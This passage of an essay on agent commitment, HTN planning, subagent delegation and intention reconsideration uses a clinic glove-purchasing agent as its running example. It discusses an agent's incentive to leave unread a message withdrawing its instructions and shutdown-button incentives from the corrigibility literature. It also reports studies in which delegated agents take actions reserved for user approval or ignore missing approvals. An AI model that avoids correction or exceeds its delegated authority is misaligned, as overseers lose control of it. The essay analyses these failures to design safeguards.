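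Sometimes, however, the goal will come about without the agent. If the receptionist has already ordered 50 boxes, an agent that formed an intention to order this morning should give it up. The strict definition doesn't allow this, because the agent has not yet placed its own order and still could. This case differs from Nell's because p would come true even if the agent did nothing. The boxes would still arrive, whereas Nell would be hit by the train. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, considers a weaker condition of roughly this kind, which lets an agent drop a goal when it believes the result would follow even without any costly action on its part. To apply this condition, an agent would have to ask what the future would be like without its own intention, which is harder than asking what the future will be like.

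### When not hearing pays

Suppose that on 10 May the agent has not yet opened the manager's message about head office, which has the subject line "Change to your instructions". If the agent opens the message, it may learn that q is false, in which case the goal will lapse and no report will go out on 15 June. If it leaves the message unopened, the goal will stand and the report will go out. An agent that ranks its possible actions by how likely they are to bring about p should therefore not open it.

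The agent could leave the message unread without violating any part of the definition, because it would still have p as a goal and would never have believed that q was false. The argument against Willie does not apply either, since leaving a message unread is consistent with the goal of sending a report. The logic does not itself give the agent an incentive to leave the message unread, because it only defines when a goal may end and does not rank plans. The incentive appears when a designer combines that rule with a planner that looks for the surest way to achieve p, and the rule does not prevent this.

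A natural repair is to move q inside the goal, so that the agent aims at "the manager has the report if the clinic wants it". The agent then gains nothing by leaving a message unread, because that doesn't change what the clinic wants. But it can also achieve this goal by making the clinic stop wanting the report, and writing one persuasive email to the manager might be less work than compiling three months of figures.

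*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes the same two pressures. The paper introduced the term "corrigible" for an agent that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. It considers an agent that pursues one set of values until somebody presses a shutdown button and another set afterwards. If the agent expects to do better by the first set, it has a reason to prevent the press, and if by the second, it has a reason to cause one. The paper examines a correction that makes the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent. This removes the agent's reason to interfere with the button, but also its reason to keep the button working, and the paper leaves the problem open.

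In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead changed the agent's aim. Their robot aims to satisfy the human's preferences but is unsure what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait so that the human can switch it off. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 90% chance that the clinic wants the gloves in its next order, which makes the order worth 10, and a 10% chance that it doesn't, which makes the order worth −50. Ordering at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a manager who knows what she wants is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because she stops the order exactly when it would do harm. This agent therefore has a reason to open the unopened message before ordering.

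The result holds only if the agent is really unsure and the human usually chooses well. If the agent is certain that the order is good, it gains nothing by waiting, and if the manager sometimes cancels good orders by mistake, waiting makes it worse off. In a 2018 reply, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL is the family of models that includes this game), Ryan Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's mistake in the robot's model of human values removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. That seems to me the decisive weakness for the clinic, since the manager is most likely to need to withdraw an instruction when the agent is wrong about something in the clinic. It is safer to give the agent no choice about receiving the manager's messages. The harness can put every message into the text for the next step, and it can stop the runs altogether if she cancels the deployment.

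### Too strong, or empty

Singh's main objection is to the definition itself. Joe intends to go to Mars to get into the history books, but then he learns about the training and decides he does not want to go through it. He meets none of the 1990 theory's three conditions for dropping a goal, because he has not been to Mars, could still go, and would still like to get into the history books. The theory therefore requires him to carry on, which is plainly too strong.

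Singh argues that the obvious remedy, letting an agent drop goals that have come to require too many resources, would make intentions redundant, because an agent that works out what is best in each new situation has no use for its earlier commitments. The rule would amount to "keep an intention for as long as it is worth keeping", which is true of any rational agent at any moment.

Singh's own proposal treats commitment as a quantity. When the agent adopts an intention, it sets its commitment equal to the benefit it expects, and it doesn't reconsider until it has spent well over that amount of effort or has run out of easy and safe things to try. A fixed amount also limits how far an agent will go to achieve its goal. His example of overcommitment is a traveller who hijacks a bus to reach the airport on time.

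I think the dilemma is more serious for Joe than for the purchasing agent. Joe is entitled to decide that Mars is not worth the training, but the agent is not entitled to make that kind of decision about the clinic's gloves, and its estimate of their worth may differ from the manager's. She wants something close to a commitment that the agent cannot drop because of cost without asking. She does need protection against the hijacked bus, but standing constraints such as the spending limit can provide some without letting the agent reconsider the goal.

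Singh raised three more technical objections in 1992, which Creel and colleagues describe and try to answer. One concerns a theorem that infers facts about the world from an agent's persistence. Under the theorem, an agent's goal p must eventually come true if the agent keeps no goal for ever, is never wrong when it believes p achieved, and never comes to believe p impossible. The objection is that this holds even if the agent does nothing to achieve p. Rao and Georgeff admit that their first theorems have the same defect, since they hold whether or not the agent acts intentionally. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents do not put off acting for ever, so that a commitment leads to a definite plan.

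Another objection is that an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. To have a persistent goal, an agent must believe that it has not yet achieved the goal, but an agent that has just placed an order cannot believe that it has not just placed one. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend actions for their results. A lumberjack who swings his axe again intends a deeper cut, so the second swing has a different goal from the first. The last objection is that the definition of intending an action requires the agent to know every step in advance, so it could not pursue two plans at once and fit their steps together along the way. The repair is to distinguish a weak intention, which commits the agent to a result, from a strong one, which adds a plan that the agent believes it is now carrying out. An agent that gathers figures for its June report while ordering gloves in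 April needs only a weak intention to produce the report.

Herzig and Longin's *C&L intention revisited* recast the 1990 theory in a simpler propositional logic and gave a complete set of axioms for it. According to Creel and colleagues, it also defined intention without mentioning actions. Rao and Georgeff had already corrected another fault in the 1990 theory, which makes an agent take as a goal whatever it believes to be inevitable. In their theory, an agent such as Strategic Bomber can be certain of a result without having it as a goal.

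Most of these changes kept the idealisation that an agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Rao and Georgeff concede this about their agents, as do Creel and colleagues. Such an agent knows at once when it may drop a goal. A real agent may have the landlord's letter and the courier's delivery form in the same context window, fail to connect them, and still send the boxes.

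## Breaking a goal into tasks and subtasks

Commitment keeps a goal in force, but to get gloves onto the shelf, the agent also has to take specific steps, such as querying a stock database and filling in an order form. If it takes ten such steps on each of its 122 mornings, the manager's four clauses have to govern more than 1,200 actions, almost none of which she mentioned.

A partial plan, like Bratman's plan to fly home, leaves details for later. Researchers in AI planning found a precise way to fill them in by breaking a large task into smaller and smaller tasks until the agent can do each one directly. The best-known version is hierarchical task network (HTN) planning.

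### From a full shelf to an order form

A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner works with primitive tasks and compound tasks. A primitive task is an action the agent can carry out directly, such as submitting an order. It has preconditions, which must hold before the agent acts, and effects, which change the state of the world. A compound task, such as "restock", must be broken down into smaller tasks. The rule for doing this is called a method. It consists of the compound task's name, a precondition, and a network of subtasks with ordering constraints between them. If the constraints don't order two subtasks, the agent may do either first.

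*Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) describes a planner that repeatedly replaces a compound task with the subtasks of a method that applies, until only primitive tasks remain. The result is a plan if the agent can carry out those tasks in some order that satisfies every constraint.

Suppose the clinic's designer writes three methods for "restock", and the planner tries them from the top:

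| Method | Precondition | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | more than 190 boxes on the shelf, or a delivery on its way | none |
| Reorder | 190 boxes or fewer, nothing on its way | choose a quantity; submit the order to the usual supplier; record it |
| Look elsewhere | 190 boxes or fewer, nothing on its way | ask the manager about a new supplier; choose a quantity; submit the order; record it |

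In the morning's work, the manager's clause about stock becomes a precondition containing the number 190. She never wrote that number, which is the clinic's reorder point of (14 + 5) × 10 boxes.

One morning in April, the shelf holds 190 boxes and no deliveries are on the way. The agent has placed five orders of 50 boxes in the past 29 days, for a total of $1,500. "Wait" does not apply, so the planner chooses "Reorder". It first tries a month's supply of 300 boxes, which would cost $1,800 at $6 each. But submitting an order has its own precondition, that the 30-day total stay within $2,000, and this order would bring the total to $3,300.

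The planner now backtracks. It returns to the most recent choice that still has an untried alternative, discards whatever followed from that choice, and tries the alternative. An order for 50 boxes costs $300 and brings the total to $1,800, so the planner has a complete plan, which is to submit an order for 50 boxes and record it.

If the usual supplier had no gloves, every quantity would fail. The planner would then go back to the choice of method and try "Look elsewhere", which begins with a message to the manager. The supplier clause takes effect here through an ordering constraint that puts asking before buying. Her answer isn't available during planning, so the agent has to plan the remaining steps once she replies. The planner can backtrack easily only because nothing has been bought yet. An agent that has already paid for 300 boxes needs to repair its plan, which is a different problem.

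A precondition also has to hold only at the moment to which it applies. *But It Was True When I Checked* (Oates, 2026) describes a robot that must ship an order and, as a separate task, do maintenance that closes the loading bay and later reopens it. The shipping method has the precondition that the bay is open. HDDL, the standard input language for HTN planners, allows the robot to check the bay, close it and then ship the order through the closed bay. The older planner SHOP2 requires the precondition to hold immediately before the method's first action. In a slightly larger version of the example, the robot's five actions can come in 30 orders. All 30 are solutions under HDDL, but only 19 are solutions under SHOP2's rule.

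Oates shows how to give other planners the stricter rule by blocking unrelated actions between the check and the first action. Even that rule would let the robot load the order while the bay is open and dispatch it after the bay has shut, because dispatching is the second action. A condition that must hold at every purchase, like the clinic's spending limit, should therefore be attached to the purchasing action rather than to a method several levels above it.

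### Subtasks that run until something happens

The plan for an order is a list of actions that the planner completes before the agent begins. Chasing a late delivery is harder to list, because nobody knows in advance how many emails it will take. Reinforcement learning has a concept that fits this better. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proposed the option, a subtask with three parts:

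- a set of states in which the agent may start it;
- a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability, in each state, that the subtask ends there.

The subtask "Chase the delivery" might start in any state where an order is more than five days old. Its policy might be to email the supplier on the first day, telephone on the second and ask for a refund on the fourth. It ends when the boxes arrive or the supplier cancels the order. The higher-level policy that chose this subtask makes no further choices until the subtask ends, and then it chooses the next one.

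If an option starts in state s, runs for k steps and ends in state s′, its value is the average of

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)

over the ways it might go. Here r₁ to rₖ are the rewards along the way, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′. The formula gives a subtask of three steps and a subtask of three weeks values on the same scale, so a planner can choose between them as if each were a single action. An agent that works for months can then plan over dozens of subtasks instead of a thousand acts.

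A badly written termination condition can keep the agent working for a long time. If the condition covers arrival and cancellation but not when the clinic no longer needs the boxes, the agent keeps telephoning. The framework allows the higher level to interrupt an option whenever a new choice would be worth more than continuing, and Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that doing so never makes the agent's behaviour worse on average. But the proof assumes correct values, and the agent has to keep comparing the two, which the option was supposed to make unnecessary.

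### Tasks without purposes

In standard HTN planning, as *HDDL* (2019) describes it, a compound task is just a name, with no preconditions or effects of its own, though some variants add them. According to *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), an HTN planner looks for actions that accomplish the initial task network, whereas a classical planner looks for actions that lead to a goal state. An HTN planner that breaks "restock" down correctly has therefore done its job whether or not the clinic needed gloves, because the task doesn't record what its designer meant it to achieve.

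The number 190 is right only if delivery takes five days. If the supplier begins to take eight days, the right figure is (14 + 8) × 10 = 220. An agent that still orders at 190 will have 110 boxes left when the delivery comes, an 11-day supply instead of 14, so it will break the manager's clause even though it followed its method exactly. If the designer had passed down the formula and told the agent to look up the current delivery time, the agent would have ordered at 220.

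Language-model agents break tasks down mostly in ordinary prose. The model may write a plan or a task list into its context or a file and tick off the items. It may also delegate to subagents. The main agent writes a prompt, the harness starts another model with its own context window, and that model returns a result when it finishes. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), the main harnesses for coding agents support subagents and give each one a restricted set of tools. Delegating keeps the main agent's history shorter. If a subagent reads forty web pages, for example, the main agent doesn't have to read them.

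*SemaClaw* (2026) describes the interface between a main agent and a subagent as "fundamentally a prompt". In the research system that *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes, a subagent starts with no knowledge of the earlier work, and the main agent can't see its intermediate steps. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) distinguishes such a subagent from a fork, which inherits everything in the main agent's context. Unless the harness forks the main agent or supplies the deployment instruction directly, a subagent receives only as much of that instruction as the main agent includes in the prompt.

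The clinic's agent might write, "Find 50 boxes of gloves for delivery this week and order them." That passes on the full goal but omits the clause about new suppliers.

### The limit that stays behind

In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in ordinary office work. In each of their 600 tasks, the user asks the agents to do some preparation but reserves the final act. For example, the agents must check vendor payments and draft a batch, but issue nothing before the user approves. They have the tools to both prepare and issue the payments. Nobody attacks the system or tries to mislead it.

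A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and networks of agents that passed work to one another as equals did so in 0.7%. Hierarchies, in which supervisors split up the work and handed it to subordinates, did so in 11.7%. Their rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. However, hierarchies also finished the most tasks (97%, against about 86% for the other arrangements).

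The limit was most often lost at the first handoff, which accounted for more than 70% of losses whether the hierarchy had one level or three. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra levels mainly add opportunities to act after the limit has been lost. Since deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and more tool calls, the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

Teams with a stronger lead model and weaker subordinates took the reserved action more often than teams made up entirely of the weaker model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as lead, lost the limit in 44.7% of tasks, more than any other model, but Sol subordinates rarely took the reserved action anyway. All-Sol hierarchies took it in 1.0% of tasks, while hierarchies using only the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano took it in about 9% on average. With Sol as lead and Nano as subordinates, the rate was 24.9%. The counts of reserved actions are more reliable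 than the counts of lost limits, because fixed rules detected the actions, while a single language model judged whether a limit had been lost.

The motivating example in *MasDrift* is weaker evidence than its experiment. In July 2026 a subagent running GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of a user's home directory. OpenAI said the model had mishandled a variable that holds the directory's location, according to The Decoder's article *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. If so, the deletion was a mistake in carrying out a task and could have happened without any delegation.

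An agent can also break a limit that the handoff still mentions. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer who finds that a document lacks the security approval it needs. The next handoff note calls the approval a formality and no reason to miss the deadline. The agent that reads the note acknowledges that the approval is missing but sends the document anyway.

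To find out what such a note has to contain, Sun and colleagues gave two models 64 handoffs, mostly damaged in this way. The models chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. That rate fell to zero when the researchers restored four pieces of information: that the action must stop, what condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what to do meanwhile. It was 7.0% when they left out only the order to stop, and it stayed at zero when they left out any one of the others. This comparison between the repairs is more informative than the 85.2% figure, which is probably higher than one would see in practice because the tasks were synthetic and the models were instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative and mere caveats as no obstacle.

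For the clinic, "the manager likes to hear about new suppliers" is a poor handoff. A better one is: "Do not order from any supplier outside this list. The manager has not approved another, and only she can. If nobody on the list has gloves, report back." The first sentence prevents an unapproved purchase, and the rest explains why and tells the subagent to report a shortage rather than do nothing while the clinic runs out.

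Even an instruction copied accurately to each subagent can fail when it sets a limit on a total. If the main agent may spend no more than $2,000 in any 30 days, and it gives that same limit to one subagent for routine orders and another for urgent ones, the two can spend $4,000 without either exceeding its limit. The main agent has to divide the money between them or make both check the same record of spending.

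Xu and colleagues also tested two defences. In the first, each agent passed a list of permissions down with the task and could tighten the list but not loosen it. This ended the reserved actions, but the agents tightened the permissions so much that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the attempted calls that the task required. In the second, a separate component drew up permissions from the user's original request and checked every tool call against them. It blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and reduced reserved actions with every model. Some reserved actions remained, at least partly because the experiment automatically approved every request for confirmation. I find the second design more convincing for the supplier clause, provided that requests for approval go to the manager, because it checks a subagent's purchase against permissions based on her own words, not a paraphrase.

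### The reason that has gone

A subagent may also keep pursuing a temporary subgoal after it has stopped serving the main goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to identify an actress as one step towards answering a question. Its first search finds her, but it runs three more searches about the same film. In another example, an agent that verifies answers keeps rejecting correct ones, so the system keeps revising them.

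At the clinic, the receptionist might order 50 boxes of gloves while a subagent is still comparing prices. The main agent can learn of the order from the stock database. But the subagent was told on Monday to buy gloves, and it will buy them on Wednesday unless news of the order reaches its context.

The remedy is to pass on the reason for a subtask along with the subtask itself. Cohen and Levesque's relativised commitments can express this reason as the background condition q, which for a subtask can be that the larger task still needs it. The prompt in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) similarly requires the planning model to state, with each short-term objective, which observed facts make the objective feasible and how the acting model can recognise that it is complete. If a necessary premise fails, the planner has to revise the objective.

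The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* advises that the brief for a delegated subtask should state the exact question, the permitted sources, tools and actions, the form of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The list doesn't include the reason for wanting the answer. A subagent with such a brief can tell when it has succeeded or got stuck, but it may not realise that its work is no longer needed.

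The subagent needs a way to find out that the reason for its task has lapsed, as well as a written record of that reason. It can reread the order records just before it buys, or the harness can let the main agent cancel the subagent. I think the check before buying is the better safeguard for gloves, because cancellation depends on the main agent running at the right moment.

### Whether written plans help

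Delegation and planning both require extra time and text, and delegation is not always worth it. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, found no consistent gain in accuracy from delegating search tasks. In one recurring failure, the main model distorted the query when passing it on.

The evidence for explicit plans is better. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix reported faults in real software. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code, and test the change. The researchers ran four models with this plan, without it, and with six variations on it.

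All four models fixed fewer faults without the plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which largely followed the same phases without instructions, presumably because of their training. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, even though they had followed the plan less closely, so a plan can apparently help a model that does not fully follow it.

Agents given a plan with a missing phase did worse overall than agents given no plan. This was partly due to DeepSeek-R1, which began to write its tool calls in the wrong format and ended many runs early, so its failures are weak evidence about planning. When the standard plan was repeated every five steps, agents departed from it less and succeeded more often.

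The plan sometimes made results worse. With the plan, each model failed to fix between 11 and 34 faults that it fixed without it. Many of these differences were due to chance, but a few persisted over repeated runs. In those cases, the model followed the instruction to write a test, wrote an incorrect one, and then repeatedly changed the code to try to pass it.

How much detail a plan should contain is less clear. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) reports that web agents with very detailed plans sometimes failed because they searched for the exact words in the plan when a looser search would have worked. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that matching the software that carries out a plan to the type of plan raised success from 48% to 92% on household tasks in a text-based simulation, and from 36% to 44% on software faults. The large gain in the simulation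 suggests that many failures there came from poor execution rather than poor plans.

A plan is also of little use to an agent that no longer knows how far it has got. In the same household simulation, Mehta and Datta (2026) report in *Plans Fade Fast* a success rate of 56.7% when the model kept its full history and 22.0% when the harness deleted all but the most recent messages. When the harness kept the plan along with those messages, the rate was 20.7%. They call this comparison descriptive because detailed records of the runs no longer exist. Still, the result is easy to understand, because a plan such as "order 50 boxes, then record the order" doesn't show whether the agent has already ordered them.

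These experiments support giving the purchasing agent a complete but fairly general plan, repeating it, and keeping a record of progress beside it. None of them lasted close to four months, so they don't show how well the agent would follow that plan in June.

### A hundred steps at 99%

Breaking work into pieces also makes it possible to check each piece before the next begins. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and errors are independent. It completes 100 steps without an error with probability

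0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Now divide the steps into ten blocks of ten. The agent gets a whole block right with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904. Let a check after each block detect every failure, and allow the agent one retry. A block then fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.0956² ≈ 0.0091, and all ten blocks succeed with probability

(1 − 0.0091)¹⁰ ≈ 0.91.

The agent is no better at any single step, and on average it repeats only about one block. But the calculation assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first. An agent that took "any 30 days" to mean a calendar month will probably do so again. If half of the failed blocks fail a second time, the probability of success is 61%, and if all of them do, it is back to 37%. Mehta and Datta mention earlier work in which repeated runs produced the same wrong interpretation. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*,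 shows how a single planning error can cause four visible defects, so that correcting them one by one leaves the planning error in place.

Dependence between errors can also help. In an extreme case, 99 runs in 100 are perfect and the other is wrong at every step. The average step is still right 99% of the time, but 99% of runs succeed without any checks, and retrying does not fix the rest. The clusters that METR found in GPT-5's failures suggest that real agents lie somewhere between this case and independence, so neither 37% nor 91% is a forecast for a real agent.

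Real checks also make mistakes. If the check misses one bad block in five, success falls from 91% to about 76%, even if errors remain independent. An agent's own statement that it has finished is a particularly poor check. Jarmak describes coding trials in which one model submitted work every time, but an external check found that it had solved only 44% of the problems. A check can also reject good work, as the verifier did in the example from Shen and colleagues. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the wrong tests led models to change code needlessly.

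The arithmetic also depends on a failed block having no lasting effect. If the connection drops after the agent submits an order but before the confirmation arrives, a retry may buy another 50 boxes. Jarmak recommends that the agent record an identifier for the order before sending it and use the same one on the retry, so that the supplier's system can recognise the repeat.

Retrying cannot undo a breach of a standing constraint. An agent can repeat a failed stock query, but if it has spent $2,300 in 30 days against a limit of $2,000, a second attempt will not bring the total back under the limit. The agent therefore has to check its spending before it places an order.

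## When to reopen a settled plan

An agent that works for four months makes many choices on its own. In March the purchasing agent might settle on buying gloves from one approved supplier, 50 boxes at a time. The manager doesn't mind how it arranges the purchases, so the agent is free to change this plan. The conditions for dropping a goal don't help it decide when to consider a change, because nobody doubts that the clinic needs gloves.

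Reconsideration means reopening a question that an intention had settled. Revision means changing the plan, and whatever depends on it, after reaching a different answer. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, by the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani, describes a traveller who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel to see a Broadway musical. Then one of her favourite artists announces a show in Washington. If she wonders whether to go to that instead, she is reconsidering. If she decides to go, she has to revise her plan by cancelling the hotel and selling her ticket. If she decides to stay with the musical, she has reconsidered her plan without revising it.

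An agent that never reconsiders its plan keeps ordering at 190 boxes even after the supplier's deliveries have slowed. But if it reconsiders before every action, it compares suppliers, quantities and dates again each morning, so having settled them in March saves it no work. The facts may also change while it is making the comparison.

### A filter with an override

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposes an architecture that avoids both extremes. One component looks for ways to carry out the agent's existing plans, and another proposes options when the agent's surroundings change. A compatibility filter then checks every option against the existing plans. If an option fits, the agent deliberates, weighing it against any competitors. If it conflicts, the agent normally considers it no further, as with the limousine option, which would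 have clashed with Bratman's afternoon meeting.

A second mechanism, the filter override, runs alongside the filter. It specifies conditions under which the agent should consider an option that conflicts with its plan. When an option meets one of these conditions, the agent weighs that option against the conflicting intention and may still decide to keep the original intention.

The filter and the override must both take less computation than deliberation, since their purpose is to save the agent from deliberating. A simple filter might reject any option that overlaps in time with an act the agent already intends. Such a filter will misclassify some options. Bratman and colleagues call it "leaky" if it lets through options that conflict with the plan and "clogged" if it blocks options that don't.

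The override is bound to make mistakes too. If it fired exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could adopt the new option as soon as it fired, without deliberating. Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible mistakes with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display and brings a new picture tube, assuming that the old one has burnt out.

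| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | What deliberation leads to, or would have led to | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Yes | Turning the contrast up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair, which is slightly better | No, the gain is smaller than the cost of deliberating |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Replacement, as planned | No, nothing changes |
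| There is a worse spare tube on site | No | Using the tube it brought | Yes, it saves the effort |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two is easy | No | Using the spare | No, it misses an easy gain |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would hold up important work | No | Using the spare | Yes, the comparison would cost more than the gain |

"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" calls an agent cautious when an incompatible option makes it reconsider its plan, and bold when it keeps the plan without reconsidering. In the last row of the table, Rosie fits the worse of two tubes, but this doesn't mean it was badly designed. A designer can make such an agent more cautious if the tubes are expensive, or bolder if they hardly differ, but an agent that misses fewer good options will also reconsider needlessly more often.

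Bratman thinks people seldom decide whether to reconsider. They have habits of reconsidering some things and not others, and he judges those habits broadly by their consequences. On this view, a person who sticks to a plan out of a reasonable habit is acting rationally, even if reconsidering would have led to a better result on that occasion. A designer who chooses the conditions for an override is choosing something like a habit for the agent.

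### A hole worth 20 points

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world for testing such policies. An agent moves around a grid containing obstacles, tiles and holes, and scores points by pushing tiles into the holes. Holes come and go during a run, so a better one may appear when the agent is halfway to the one it has chosen.

According to Cariani's account of their design, the agent reopens the question of which hole to fill if

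score of the new hole − score of the current hole > v,

where the experimenter chooses v. A high v makes the agent bold. A negative v makes it reconsider even for holes worth somewhat less than its present one, and if v is minus infinity, it considers every option.

Once the question is open, the agent can compare the holes by their likely value. For a hole h that needs n tiles, this is

LV(h) = score(h) / [dist(a, h) + 2 × dist(h, t₁) + … + 2 × dist(h, tₙ)],

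where dist(a, h) is the distance from the agent to the hole and t₁ to tₙ are the tiles. The formula counts each tile's distance twice, presumably because the agent has to fetch the tile and bring it back.

Suppose v is 5 and the agent is heading for a hole worth 12 points, 3 squares away. The hole needs one tile, which lies 2 squares from it. A new hole worth 20 points then appears 9 squares away, with its tile 3 squares from it. The scores differ by 8, which exceeds v, so the override makes the agent deliberate. But the current hole has a likely value of 12 / (3 + 4) ≈ 1.71, and the new one has a likely value of 20 / (9 + 6) ≈ 1.33. The agent therefore keeps its original target, and the time it spent deliberating is wasted.

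The rule can also miss a good option. Suppose the new hole is worth 16 points and is 2 squares away, with a tile beside it. Its likely value is 16 / (2 + 2) = 4, more than twice that of the current hole. The difference in score is only 4, so the override doesn't fire and the agent keeps to its plan. Lowering v to 3 would trigger the override here, but the agent would also stop to deliberate about more holes that it ends up rejecting.

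With two holes and two tiles, working out the likely values is hardly more work than comparing the scores. Pollack and Ringuette acknowledged that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is that simple. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack describes a larger version of Tileworld that gives the agent more to deliberate about. Tiles and holes have shapes, and matching them earns extra points. The agent can carry several tiles at once, but it then burns fuel faster and must refuel sooner. Its fuel level is therefore a condition it has to maintain, like the clinic's stock of gloves.

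### When the world speeds up

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to study how often an agent should reconsider its plan. Their agents reconsidered at set points instead of comparing scores. As Cariani describes the experiments, a cautious agent deliberated from scratch at every tick, an intermediate one did so after a fixed number of ticks, and a bold one waited until it had finished with its current hole. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering. Cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

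Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), compared bold and cautious agents in a similar world. They used a grid 20 squares wide and ran each condition 25 times for 15,000 time steps. A new hole appeared every 60 to 240 steps and lasted for 240 to 960. They varied the world's dynamism, which is how fast it changes relative to the agent's actions, from 1 to 80. When planning took no time, the bold agent scored higher up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent scored higher beyond that. When making a plan took four time steps, the cautious agent's performance dropped the most because it replanned after every step.

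Pollack's results in the larger Tileworld seem different at first because the most committed agent did better on average than the least committed at every rate of change. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. The t statistic, which compares a difference with the random variation between trials, rose from 1.1 in the slowest world to 7.0 at a dynamism of 20, then fell to 0.7 in the fastest world, at 60. The differences in the slowest and fastest worlds could therefore easily be due to chance.

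Pollack explains the rise and fall by two effects that both grow as the world speeds up. In a slow world, few new options arise and the agent has plenty of time to consider them. In a faster one, the agent loses more by stopping to think, so commitment helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so missing a good one matters more. In the fastest world, both agents failed at almost everything.

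Pollack's results are probably compatible with the advantage that Schut and Wooldridge found for caution in fast worlds. They found it when planning took no time, whereas Pollack's agents lost time by reasoning. Her most committed agent also reconsidered occasionally, while the bold agents in the other experiments did not reconsider until they had finished their plans. An agent that is mostly committed but has an override avoids some of the losses of a completely bold one.

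### Deliberation as an action

These results create a difficulty for designers. The right degree of commitment depends on how fast the world changes, and the designer may not know that in advance. Schut and Wooldridge therefore let the agent decide as it goes along. They adapt an idea of Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberation as one more action that the agent can choose:

value of deliberating = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time spent.

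If deliberating is worth more than simply taking the next step in the plan, the agent deliberates. This is metareasoning, or reasoning about whether to reason. Calculating the expected improvement exactly could take longer than deliberating, so the agent needs an estimate. In Tileworld, it carries on with its plan if

distance to the intended hole < (average distance to a square on the grid) / (estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated).

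Suppose the intended hole is 6 squares away and the average distance is 10. If the agent estimates that one new hole has appeared, the right-hand side is 10 and it carries on. If it estimates two, the right-hand side is 5 and it deliberates. The agent knows how often holes appear, but it isn't told when or where.

When planning took no time, this adaptive agent outperformed both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. When planning took longer, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made fewer moves. It reconsidered more often when the world changed faster and when planning was slower. Schut and Wooldridge attribute the latter to the greater chance that something will change while the agent is planning.

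The first of Cariani's two objections is that distance and the number of new holes are only two of many things that affect whether deliberation is worthwhile. The estimate leaves out how many points the holes are worth and how close the new ones are. Which facts matter can also change during a run. An agent that needs only a few more points to reach a target should look out for a small hole nearby, even if it has been pursuing large ones.

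His deeper objection is that the comparison doesn't seem to be metareasoning. The agent applies a simple test to its surroundings, and the test would work the same way if nobody described its two sides as the values of acting and deliberating. Anything that starts or stops deliberation is metareasoning in a loose sense, but calling it that explains little and doesn't show that the test should compare estimated values, as deliberation does.

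This second objection doesn't affect the Tileworld results, since the test worked there whatever we call it. The choice of measures is a bigger problem for the clinic. Schut and Wooldridge told their agent the rate at which holes appear and kept that rate constant, which they admit is a demanding assumption. But nobody can tell the purchasing agent how often a better glove supplier comes along.

### A discount on gloves

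One could extend Pollack and Ringuette's rule beyond Tileworld by comparing how desirable two options are overall instead of how many points they score. Cariani rejects this because working out overall desirability is what deliberation is for, so the override would take about as much work as the deliberation it is supposed to avoid.

He proposes looking only at determinants of desirability, the separate factors that make an option better or worse, and only at those the agent can assess at little or no cost. The override fires if, for at least one such determinant d,

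d(new option) − d(current option) > τ,

where each determinant has its own threshold τ. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is then the special case that uses only points. The agent compares two options only if they answer the same question, such as which hole to fill next. If its plan contains no answer to that question yet, the new option stays out until the question arises in the ordinary course of planning.

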